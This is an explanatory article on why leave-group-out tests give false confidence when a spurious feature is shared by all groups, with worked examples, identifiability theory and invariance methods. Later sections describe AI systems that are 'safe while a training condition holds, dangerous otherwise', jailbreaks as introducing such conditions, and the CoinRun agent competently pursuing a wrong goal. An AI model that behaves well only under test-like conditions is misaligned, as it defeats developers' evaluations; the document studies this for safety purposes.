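# When every training and test group shares the same spurious feature: why leave-group-out tests can give false confidence

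## What does a leave-group-out test check, and what can it miss?

Developers usually estimate how well a machine-learning model will work on new examples by training it on one part of their data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. A leave-group-out test is stricter. Developers sort the data into groups, such as patients, hospitals, topics or countries, and hold back one whole group at a time while training on the others. A good score on the held-out group is evidence that the model has learned something that carries over between groups.

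A leave-group-out test can miss a model's reliance on an accidental clue if that clue reveals the right answer in every group. The model will do well on each held-out group but fail on data without the clue.

AI developers have a particular reason to want such tests. In some deployments, a failure would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. Developers can't test the system in those situations beforehand, so they imitate them with situations that they keep out of training.

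### The procedure

A group is a subset of the data whose members share some attribute; the literature also calls it an "environment" or a "domain". Any attribute can define the groups. scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.LeaveOneGroupOut*, the reference page for a common software routine that runs the test, gives the year the samples were collected as one example.

1. Mark every example with the group it belongs to.
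2. Set aside all the examples of one group.
3. Train a fresh model on the remaining groups. Everything else that adapts to data, such as the scaling of measurements or the choice of a decision threshold, also uses only these groups.
4. Run the model on the group set aside and record the score.
5. Repeat until each group has served once as the test group.

In symbols, let $D_g$ be the data of group $g$, with $n_g$ examples, and let $f_{-g}$ be the model that results from training on every group except $g$. The error on group $g$ is

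$$E_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in D_g} L\big(y_i, f_{-g}(x_i)\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its right answer and $L$ is the penalty for the model's answer (in the simplest case, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). There are as many models as groups, so the test rates a way of training more than any single model.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical and applied research, distinguishes two ways of averaging these errors. Averaging over all examples gives larger groups more weight, while averaging over groups weights each group equally. The tutorial also advises reporting each group's result separately, since either average can hide a group on which the model does badly.

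Developers want to know the model's expected error under the deployment distribution, meaning across the situations it will meet in use. They use held-out groups as a substitute for those situations, often because they have nothing better. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) observe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in many applications it isn't feasible to collect data that match what the model will encounter in deployment.

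### How it differs from a random split

A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets without regard to group, so both sets contain examples from every group. The score measures how well the model does on new examples from groups it was trained on, which is a different and usually easier task than predicting for new groups.

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a constructed dataset modelled on recordings of brain activity. It has 30 people, with 20 short segments from each, and all of a person's segments share the same label. A random split of the segments gives an accuracy of 97.0%, while leaving out one person at a time gives 71.0%, with individual results from 50% to 95%. In the random split, a model can learn to recognise a person's recordings and reuse that person's label. In a second constructed dataset, of examinations from three medical centres, a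 mixed split gives 93.0%, while holding out each centre in turn gives 89.0%, 80.0% and 61.0%. Baygin and colleagues chose these numbers to show a mechanism, so they don't indicate how large the gap is in practice.

In practice, the gap between random-split and grouped scores varies a good deal. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) compares the two kinds of split on UCI-HAR, a dataset of motion-sensor readings from people performing everyday activities. The macro-F1 score, which averages a measure of correct detection across the activities, was 0.967 with a random split and 0.935 with a split by person. The grouped result had a spread of 0.034, about as large as the gap, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a difference.

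*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a clearer difference. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, trained probes to detect prompts that attack a language model or ask it for harmful content. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The data came from 18 datasets, two of which were merged for the leave-group-out test. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation, which repeats the random split so that every example is tested once, gave an AUC of 0.996 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Holding out whole datasets lowered it to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

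The makeup of the collection explains much of the drop. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so any sign of which of these datasets a prompt came from also indicated its label. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Single-label datasets don't explain the whole drop, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. In this case, the leave-group-out test revealed a weakness that the random split had hidden.

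Shuffling data is so routine that it is easy to overlook the information it removes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This removed the information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next.

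### Intended rules and proxy rules

The intended rule is the behaviour or goal the designers want the model to learn. A proxy rule is a different rule that gives the same or nearly the same results on the available data. Langosco and colleagues draw this distinction for agents trained by reward. Their best-known case is the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right of the training levels and the agent learned to run right.

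Proxy rules usually rest on a feature that is only accidentally linked to the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so the rule "green means cow" works well on those photographs but fails on one of a cow on a beach.

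A leave-group-out test can expose a spurious feature only if the feature's link to the right answer differs across the groups. If a model relies on a group-specific shortcut, which predicts the right answer in some groups but not others, its score drops when the held-out group lacks that link. A shared spurious feature predicts the right answer in the same way in every available group but not in deployment, so relying on it doesn't lower the score on any held-out group.

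Many real features fall between these two. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. Holding out either country would show only a small difference, and a model that relied on pasture would still score fairly well in both.

### An invented example: forged invoices

In this invented example, a company wants a classifier to spot forged invoices. It has 10,000 invoices from five countries, with 1,000 genuine and 1,000 forged from each. The intended rule is to flag an invoice when the supplier, the tax number and the bank account do not belong together. But the company made all its forged samples with one tool, which prints the amounts in a font that no genuine invoice uses, so the classifier could use the proxy rule of flagging that font. In deployment, half of the invoices are again forged, but the forgers use other tools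 and the font never appears.

In a comparison case, the tool supplied the forgeries for only three of the countries, Austria, Brazil and Canada. The Danish and Egyptian forgeries came from elsewhere and have their own quirks, a blurred logo in Denmark and a wrong date format in Egypt. In both cases the classifier learns whatever surface cues appear in its training data, and it accepts any invoice that has none of them.

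| Where the font marks the forgeries | Random split | Leave-country-out test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In three of the five countries | 100% | 80% (100% in three countries, 50% in two) | 50% |
| In all five countries | 100% | 100% (in every country) | 50% |

The classifier scores 50% because it accepts everything, including the forged half. The random split gives 100% in both versions because each cue appears in both the training and test data.

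When the font is a group-specific shortcut, the leave-country-out test reveals a problem. With Denmark held out, the training data contain the odd font and the wrong date format but no blurred logos, so the classifier misses every Danish forgery. The 80% average is still far too optimistic as a forecast of deployment, but the 50% results in two countries should worry the company.

A leave-group-out test gives no warning when the same font marks the forgeries in every country. Whichever country the company holds out, the model can learn the font from the other four and use it to detect forgeries in the fifth. Adding a sixth country would produce another score of 100% if its forgeries came from the same tool, but a few dozen forgeries from a different tool would expose the problem at once. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes the more general point that the diversity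 of the groups matters more than their number, and that if the spurious link is the same in every group, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right rule.

The same limit applies to a diagnostic that Fomin built on his test. For each feature, he divides its weight after one dataset is removed by its weight in the full classifier, and he records the lowest ratio across all removals. A ratio far below 1 marks a shortcut that depends on particular datasets, and 28 to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. He takes a ratio near 1 to mean that the feature probably captures a genuine pattern of attack. But a feature that accompanied malicious prompts by accident in every dataset would also have a ratio near 1.

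### Why this is neither leakage nor overfitting

Data leakage, in the narrow sense, means that information about the test examples reaches the model during training. It is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of it from 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. Typical causes are duplicates that appear in both the training and test sets, and choosing input features using the whole dataset. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the feature-selection problem with 10,000 columns of pure noise and 60 random labels. Choosing the most promising columns before the split gives an accuracy of 93.3%, even though the data contain nothing to learn. Choosing them within each training set gives 51.7%.

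The invoice test has no comparable fault, because no Danish invoice influences the training while Denmark is the test group. A standard check for leakage would also find nothing. Baygin and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis, after which accuracy should fall to chance. Accuracy on the invoices would fall as expected, because shuffling also breaks the link between the font and the labels.

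Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to cover any spurious relationship that arises from how the data were collected, and by that definition the font is leakage. The narrower sense is more useful here because separating training and test data more strictly fixes the faults described above, but not the problem with the font.

Overfitting is a different failure. scikit-learn's guide *Cross-validation* describes the extreme case, a model that only repeats the labels of the samples it has seen. It scores perfectly on those samples but cannot predict anything else. An ordinary random split exposes this because it tests the model on new examples. The font rule, however, does work on new examples, as long as they come from the same tool.

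Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, separate overfitting from shortcuts in the same way, with a small experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. A test set with shapes of random size would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the location rule would still work if the positions stayed the same. Similarly, held-out groups test a rule only in the ways they differ from the training groups. More data alone doesn't solve this, since Geirhos and colleagues note that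 even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### A pass does not convict the model

A model that passes in these conditions may or may not be using the shared feature. Suppose a second invoice classifier has learned to compare suppliers, tax numbers and bank accounts. Like the classifier that looks for the font, it scores 100% on the random split and in every held-out country. It then scores 100% in deployment as well. The company cannot tell from the test results which of the two classifiers relies on the font.

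Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about agents. An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal only if a proxy is correlated with the intended goal in training, but that correlation doesn't guarantee that it will. The outcome also depends heavily on which rules the model and the training method favour. The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy more often when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, so a conspicuous font is more of a concern than one that is hard to notice.

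There is evidence that models sometimes learn more than an available shortcut. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests this in natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence bears on another. In some datasets for this task, a model can often find the right label from part of the input without using the rest, the context. The researchers took examples of this kind and edited the context so that the right label changed. Models trained on the full input responded to the edited context, overriding a strong signal in the unchanged part. Scores on the unedited examples could not have shown whether the models used the context, because the shortcut and the full input lead to the same label in those examples.

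## What does a pass prove about a new group?

A run of passes can support a firm statement about new groups, on the condition that they come from the same population as the tested ones. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and has decided what counts as a pass, say 90% accuracy within a group. The developer then draws $k$ fresh groups at random from a large population of groups, and the model passes on all of them. If the model would fail on a share $p$ of that population, the chance of $k$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the share of failing groups:

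$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Groups tested, all passed | 1 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the share of failing groups | 95% | 45% | 14% | 5% | 1% |

After five passes out of five, the developer can rule out only that the model fails on 45% or more of groups. If it failed that often, it would pass five in a row at most one time in twenty. The true failure rate may well be zero, but five groups are too few to show it.

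Collecting more examples from the same groups doesn't tighten the bound. Another thousand invoices from each of five countries would make each country's score more precise, but the developer would still have sampled only five countries.

### Why leave-one-out folds only approximate the bound

The formula applies to one finished model and groups that were not used to build it, but a leave-group-out test trains a new model in each round, or fold. Developers usually then train a final model on all the groups, and no fold has tested that model. This difference alone may do little harm, since a model trained on one more group will often be slightly better than the models trained in the folds.

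The overlap between folds is a bigger problem. With five groups, any two fold models share three of their four training groups, and each group is tested in one fold and used for training in the other four. A single unusual group that leads training to a good rule does so in four of the five folds, so the five passes are not independent evidence. If the folds always passed or failed together, five passes would be no more evidence than one, and the bound would be 95% instead of 45%. The real bound is somewhere between the two and can't be worked out from the scores alone.

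Developers also tend to look at the fold results while they are still choosing features and settings. If they keep adjusting the method until every fold passes, they have partly selected for passing. Setting some groups aside until the model is final avoids all of these difficulties, but it leaves fewer groups for training. A developer who sets aside five of ten hospitals can train on only the other five, and still gets a bound of 45%.

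### When deployment lies outside the population

The bound also assumes that the deployment group is drawn from the same population as the test groups. Whether a shared spurious feature breaks this assumption depends on how the groups came to share it.

The sampled groups may share the spurious feature by luck. If forgers use the odd font in 90% of the world's countries and a company samples five countries at random, the chance that all five have the font is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. A classifier that relies on the font will therefore often pass in all five. It would then fail in 10% of countries, well within the bound of 45%. With 60 sampled countries, the chance that all of them have the font falls to 0.2%. Random sampling protects against sharing by luck, and the formula already allows for it.

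In the invoice example, however, all the forgeries came from one tool. The company therefore sampled from a population of countries with forgeries from that tool, where the font rule never fails. However many test groups the detector passed, the results would correctly reflect that population's failure rate of zero. Deployment includes forgeries from other tools, so it is a different population, and the formula's bound does not apply to it. To apply the bound, a developer needs a separate argument that the process that produced the test groups will also produce the groups met in use.

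### A worked example

Exact numbers are easiest to get from a small invented model of patients in several hospitals. The task is to predict $Y$, the severity of a patient's illness. Severity depends on a risk factor $x$ and on other influences $e$ that nobody has recorded. The record also contains $s$, the dose of a drug that a doctor prescribed after judging how ill the patient was:

$$Y = x + e, \qquad s = mY + n$$

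All quantities are deviations from their averages. The terms $x$, $e$ and $n$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, where $n$ stands for the doctors' varying habits. The number $m$ is the strength of the link between severity and dose, and $m = 2$ in every hospital in the data. The intended rule predicts severity from the risk factor, so its prediction is $x$. Its error is $e$, so its mean squared error is 1.0.

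A model that also uses the dose does much better. On the basis of $x$ alone, the best guess for $Y$ is $x$, with an error variance of 1. The dose supplies another guess, $s/2$, whose error is $n/2$ with a variance of 1/4. The best way to combine two independent guesses is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which means 1 for $x$ and 4 for $s/2$:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1 \cdot x + 4 \cdot (s/2)}{1 + 4} = \frac{x + 2s}{5}$$

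The combination has an error variance of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Since $m$ is the same everywhere, training on any selection of hospitals produces this combination, given enough patients, and its squared error in every held-out hospital is 0.2. A developer who compares the two rules with a leave-hospital-out test sees a squared error of 0.2 for the proxy rule and 1.0 for the intended rule, and chooses the proxy rule.

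Now let the model run in a new hospital where the link has some other strength $m'$. Substituting $s = m'Y + n$ into the formula gives a squared error of

$$(0.8 - 0.4m')^2 + (1 - 0.4m')^2 + 0.16$$

| Link between severity and dose in the new hospital | Proxy rule $(x+2s)/5$ | Intended rule $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $m' = 2$, as in the data | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $m' = 1$, half as strong | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| $m' = 0$, dose unrelated to severity | 1.8 | 1.0 |
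| $m' = -2$, the sickest patients get the least | 5.96 | 1.0 |

Predicting the average for every patient would give an error of 2.0. With $m' = 0$ the proxy rule is barely better than that, and with $m' = -2$ it is about three times worse.

The proxy rule, which uses the dose, has the lower error whenever $m'$ lies between about 0.65 and 3.85, a wide range around the value in the data. A developer with good reason to think that new hospitals prescribe roughly as the old ones do should therefore prefer it. That reason has to come from knowledge of how doctors prescribe, because the scores would be the same whether the new hospitals had $m' = 2$ or $m' = -2$.

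A small difference between the groups doesn't change the outcome of the test either. Suppose two hospitals have $m = 1.8$ and $m = 2.2$. A model trained in the second and tested in the first has a squared error of 0.27, and the reverse gives 0.21. Both are still far below 1.0, so the proxy rule again scores better. Someone looking for a relation that stays the same across the two hospitals could still find the intended rule, because the best weight on $x$ alone is exactly 1 in both, while the best weights on $x$ and $s$ together change from 0.24 and 0.42 in the first to 0.17 and 0.38 in the second. But a leave-group-out test measures error rather than stability, and the unstable relation has the lower error.

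### How much must the groups differ?

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* generalizes the condition for finding the stable relation. In its model, some features relate to the answer in the same way in every group, and a further $r$ dimensions of features are spurious. The groups differ only in how the spurious features are linked to the answer. All relations are linear and all quantities normally distributed, as in the hospital example.

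The paper measures group diversity with a separation parameter, $\gamma$ (gamma). Fix a value $x$ of the stable features and take the average of spurious feature $j$ in each group. Let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest of these averages. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(x)^2\big]}$$

In the hospital example, patients with risk factor $x$ receive an average dose of $mx$, so $\gamma$ equals the range of $m$ across hospitals. It is 0.4 for the two hospitals with $m = 1.8$ and $m = 2.2$, and 0 if every hospital has $m = 2$.

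Because $\gamma$ uses only the largest gap, it can be high even when the records contain a spurious feature whose link to severity never varies. Suppose the records also include each patient's length of stay, another spurious feature. In three hospitals, the links of severity to dose and to length of stay are (2, 2), (0, 2) and (−2, 2). Here $\gamma$ is 4, which looks like ample diversity, even though length of stay is a shared spurious feature. Any mixture of $x$ and length of stay has the same relation to severity in all three hospitals, so comparing the hospitals cannot separate $x$ from length of stay.

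For this reason the paper adds an environment-difference matrix. Write $\mu_g$ for the list of link strengths in group $g$. The matrix adds up the differences between all pairs of groups:

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{g < h} (\mu_g - \mu_h)(\mu_g - \mu_h)^\top$$

Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the groups differ. For the three hospitals the rank is 1, although there are two spurious features. If the rank equals $r$, every spurious direction varies across at least some of the groups. The paper proves that the stable features are then identifiable, except in cases where effects cancel exactly. "Identifiable" means that no other set of features of the same size has an unchanging relation to the answer. Because $G$ groups can differ in at most $G - 1$ independent directions, the rank condition needs at least $r + 1$ groups. Five countries could therefore satisfy it for at most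 four spurious dimensions.

The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fewer groups can be enough when the spurious variation has a simple structure, as seems to be the case in the paper's synthetic tests. By default, these tests use 20 features, 4 of them stable, and only 4 groups, although the rank condition would require 17. When $\gamma$ was 0.1, the procedure identified the stable features with 20% accuracy, the same as random choice. When $\gamma$ was 0.6, it found all of them.

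If the links are the same in all groups, no such structure can help, because the stable features are then unidentifiable at any sample size (Corollary 4.7 of the paper). The proof is that the features and answers have the same joint distribution in every group, so the groups are in effect one dataset cut into pieces, and every set of features has the same relation to the answer in all of them. In the hospital example with $m = 2$ throughout, this is true of $x$, $s$ and any mixture of the two.

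Diversity just above zero is little better in practice. Under some further assumptions, the number of examples required grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the range of $m$ across hospitals quadruples the number of patients needed. Computing time may also be an obstacle. The paper assumes that a certain search problem has no fast solution. If so, there are datasets where an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm could. These datasets are constructed worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that ordinary datasets resemble them.

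### Results on image datasets

The paper also reports tests on three standard image collections. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of each handwritten digit tends to match its label. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. In Waterbirds, the task is to identify the type of bird, and the spurious feature is the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. It covers ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, which is a method for finding rules that are equally good in all groups, and group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest error.

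| Dataset | Training method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Ordinary | 54% | 76% |
| ColoredMNIST | Invariant risk minimisation | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | Invariant risk minimisation | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | Invariant risk minimisation | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

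The paper cautions that "diversity" in these tests is only a stand-in for the formal $\gamma$. The stand-in is reasonable for ColoredMNIST, where the researchers varied how much the link between colour and label differed from one training group to another. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they instead weakened the shortcut in all groups together, from a shared bias of 0.9 in the low-diversity setting to 0 in the high-diversity setting. The improvement on those two datasets shows that models do better when there is less of a shortcut to learn, which hardly anyone would dispute, but it provides little evidence about variation between groups.

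ColoredMNIST is thus the best evidence of the three, and it also lets us compare the effects of diversity and quantity. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 54% with 2,000 images and no difference between the groups, and 69% with 1,000 images and a moderate difference ($\gamma = 0.4$). But invariant risk minimisation was 7 points ahead of ordinary training even when the groups didn't differ, which Corollary 4.7 gives no reason to expect. Presumably the lead comes from some other effect of the method on training.

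### Training for rules that hold in every group

Invariant risk minimisation is the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for problems like the cows on green pasture. A model first turns its input into a set of features $\Phi$, and a simple classifier $\beta$ then makes the prediction from these features. The method looks for the pair with the lowest average error, but admits only pairs in which $\beta$ is the best possible classifier for $\Phi$ in each group separately:

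$$\min_{\Phi, \beta} \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} R_g(\Phi, \beta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{b} R_g(\Phi, b) \ \text{for every group } g$$

Here $R_g$ is the error in group $g$. A feature whose link to the answer changes between groups would need a different $\beta$ in each, so the constraint is meant to exclude it. If the link is the same in every group, the constraint does not exclude the feature. In the hospital example with $m = 2$ in every hospital, $(x + 2s)/5$ is the best rule in each hospital and also has the lowest average error. Invariant risk minimisation therefore returns the same proxy rule as ordinary training.

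Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many groups invariant risk minimization needs when the links between spurious features and the label do vary across groups. In their two-label classification setup, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while $d_e$ "environmental" features have averages that depend on both the label and the group. They assumed unlimited data from each group, so any failure would come from the method rather than from a small sample.

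In the linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a sharp threshold. With more than $d_e$ groups, the method recovers exactly the rule that uses only the fixed features. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some rule that uses environmental features alone has a lower error on the training groups than the best rule based on the fixed features. The threshold of $d_e + 1$ groups matches the $r + 1$ of the rank condition, although one result concerns two labels and the other a continuous quantity. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than groups, which would put most real collections below the threshold.

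Their result for non-linear models is closer to the situation of a developer whose model has passed every test. They prove that a model can come very close to the optimum of the method's practical version, and behave almost exactly like the intended rule on the training groups, yet fail on a group whose feature averages are far enough from those in training. On that group, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model for nearly all inputs. If the environmental features' usual link to the label is reversed there, the model's accuracy falls almost to zero. The theorem establishes only that such a model exists, not that training would produce it, but good scores on groups similar to the training groups would not rule it out.

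### A method that can decline to answer

An older method built on the same idea behaves very differently when the groups are alike. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that the relation between a quantity and its direct causes should stay the same when conditions change elsewhere. Their method, invariant causal prediction, is for finding causes, and it works as follows:

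1. Take every possible subset of the recorded features, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, check whether a single linear formula predicts the answer in all groups, with errors that follow the same distribution everywhere and don't depend on the features in the subset.
3. Keep all the subsets that pass this check.
4. Report only the features that appear in every subset kept.

The empty subset passes if the answer itself has the same distribution in all groups. It failed in one of the paper's real examples, in which biologists switched off individual genes, because the activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in those experiments than in undisturbed cells. Once the researchers accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two conditions, so the subset with that gene passed.

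Peters and colleagues note that if all groups are identical and the data are normally distributed, every subset of features passes. Invariant causal prediction can report only the features common to all passing subsets, and the empty subset is one of them, so it reports none. It therefore returns an empty list on the hospital data with $m = 2$ throughout, whereas the leave-hospital-out test on the same data gives the proxy rule a perfect record.

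The hospital example also shows which differences between groups the method can use. The table assumes unlimited data:

| What differs between hospitals | Subsets that pass | Features reported | Held-out error of the rule using $x$ and $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Empty, $x$, $s$, $x$ with $s$ | None | 0.2 |
| The link to the dose (1.8 and 2.2) | Empty, $x$ | None | 0.21 and 0.27 |
| The average risk factor | $x$, $x$ with $s$ | $x$ | 0.2 |

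When only the link to the dose varies, the subsets containing $s$ fail. Severity still has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the empty subset passes and the list stays empty. When the hospitals differ in their patients' average risk, the empty subset fails and the method reports $x$, even though the dose is still linked to severity in the same way everywhere. The dose can't get onto the list in any of the three cases because the subset containing only $x$ always passes, yet the leave-hospital-out test favours the rule with the dose in all of them.

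Invariant causal prediction is cautious enough that it can return an empty list, which gives a developer nothing to predict with. The table shows that this can happen even when the groups hold useful information. The method's guarantee also assumes that no group changes how the answer arises from its causes and, in the basic version, that nothing hidden influences both the features and the answer. With limited data, the true causes pass the check only with a high probability that the user sets, so the method will occasionally report a feature that is not a cause. Still, for someone deciding whether to trust a model in a new hospital, an empty list is more informative than an error of 0.2, because it indicates that the data from these hospitals aren't enough to determine which features matter.

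### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction. He invented the word "grue" for objects that are green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. Examining more emeralds before then doesn't help, and neither does holding out one country's emeralds at a time, because both statements pass in every country.

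Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". The evidence alone doesn't make either vocabulary the natural one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the riddle to AI safety. They define "saferous" as "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Developers who train a system on safe responses have also trained it on saferous ones, and the training data doesn't determine which it has learned. They add that most techniques for getting language models to ignore their safety training can be seen as introducing such a condition.

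They connect the riddle to the No Free Lunch theorems, the simplest of which is a counting argument. Suppose there are 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. $19^{16}$ functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 outputs. Without some prior preference among functions, the guess most people would make, that 0 goes to 0, is no better than any other. Experience with earlier problems can't justify such a preference, because generalizing from them to the next problem raises the same difficulty.

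Ebtekar and colleagues suggest preferring rules that are easy to reach from the information one already has. They build on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program as a predictor and gives shorter programs more weight. A standing objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, which is a version of Goodman's point about vocabulary. They therefore measure length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already look up, including existing languages and software. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this method only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out the method exactly, and the guarantee covers only one way of scoring predictions, which rewards well-judged probabilities.

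This is a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" for anyone whose vantage point makes "green" the shorter description. It helps less with the proxy rules that worry developers. The researchers leave the problem of "saferous" itself to future work. Many proxy rules also aren't contrived the way "grue" is. "Flag the odd font" is a shorter instruction than "check whether the supplier, the tax number and the bank account belong together", so a preference for short programs could favour the font rule.

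Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether an ideal learner with the same data would also recognise waterbirds by the water behind them. If it would not, better algorithms might fix the mistake. If it would, the problem is missing information rather than the algorithm, and the developers should work out what they know that the data lack and supply it. The hospital example with $m = 2$ throughout is a case of missing information. The dose improves predictions in every hospital in the data, and the ideal method can do worse than a simple rule by only a limited amount in total, so after enough patients it would use the dose too. To predict well in a hospital with different prescribing habits, it would need some evidence that habits differ.

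## Which goal does an agent learn when two fit every level?

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. The standard demonstration is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues.

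### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, sees the screen as pixels, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so each has its own layout. The game belongs to Procgen, a suite built to test whether agents can handle levels they have never played. An agent that trains on only a few fixed levels can succeed on them by memorising sequences of moves.

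Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the network's starting values.

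### Testing on unseen levels

A leave-group-out test with levels as the groups would not have revealed the problem, because the program puts the coin at the right in every level it generates. For the agents of Langosco and colleagues this is an inference. However, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, ran a closely related test on the original version of the game, with the coin at the end as usual. They varied the number of training levels, trained two agents for each number, and measured how many levels the agents completed:

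| Number of training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96% and 99.97% | 61.81% and 64.13% |
| 1,000 | 99.67% and 99.70% | 74.93% and 73.46% |
| 10,000 | 99.47% and 99.39% | 97.53% and 97.44% |
| 100,000 | 99.57% and 99.37% | 99.25% and 99.35% |

Testing on unseen levels was very good at exposing memorisation. An agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on those levels but failed more than a third of new ones. Hilton and colleagues suspect that it had memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level, a shortcut specific to that level. With 100,000 training levels, this problem almost disappeared. Each percentage comes from 10,000 test runs, so the failure rate with that many training levels is almost certainly below 1% on levels from this program.

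The main agent in the same article completes about 99.5% of ordinary levels. Other researchers later placed this agent in levels where the coin had been moved. It carried on to the right-hand end and ignored the coin unless it bumped into it by accident. These levels came from the slightly different Procgen version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only thing new to the agent. Even so, the agent turned out not to be looking for the coin.

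### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous because, while an incapable agent can cause accidents, a capable one can use its skills to reach whatever states the wrong goal requires, however bad they are.

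To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left runs over possible goals $R$ and gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing one of them. The sum on the right runs over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to the immediate surroundings without any goal. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new setting is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

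Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They reported the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. A path that led reliably to the goal's former location scored 14.1 under the goal-seeker explanation and 30 under the device explanation. A path that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, so the device explained it better. They acknowledge that in larger environments the calculation soon becomes unmanageable and it is hard to decide which goals to include.

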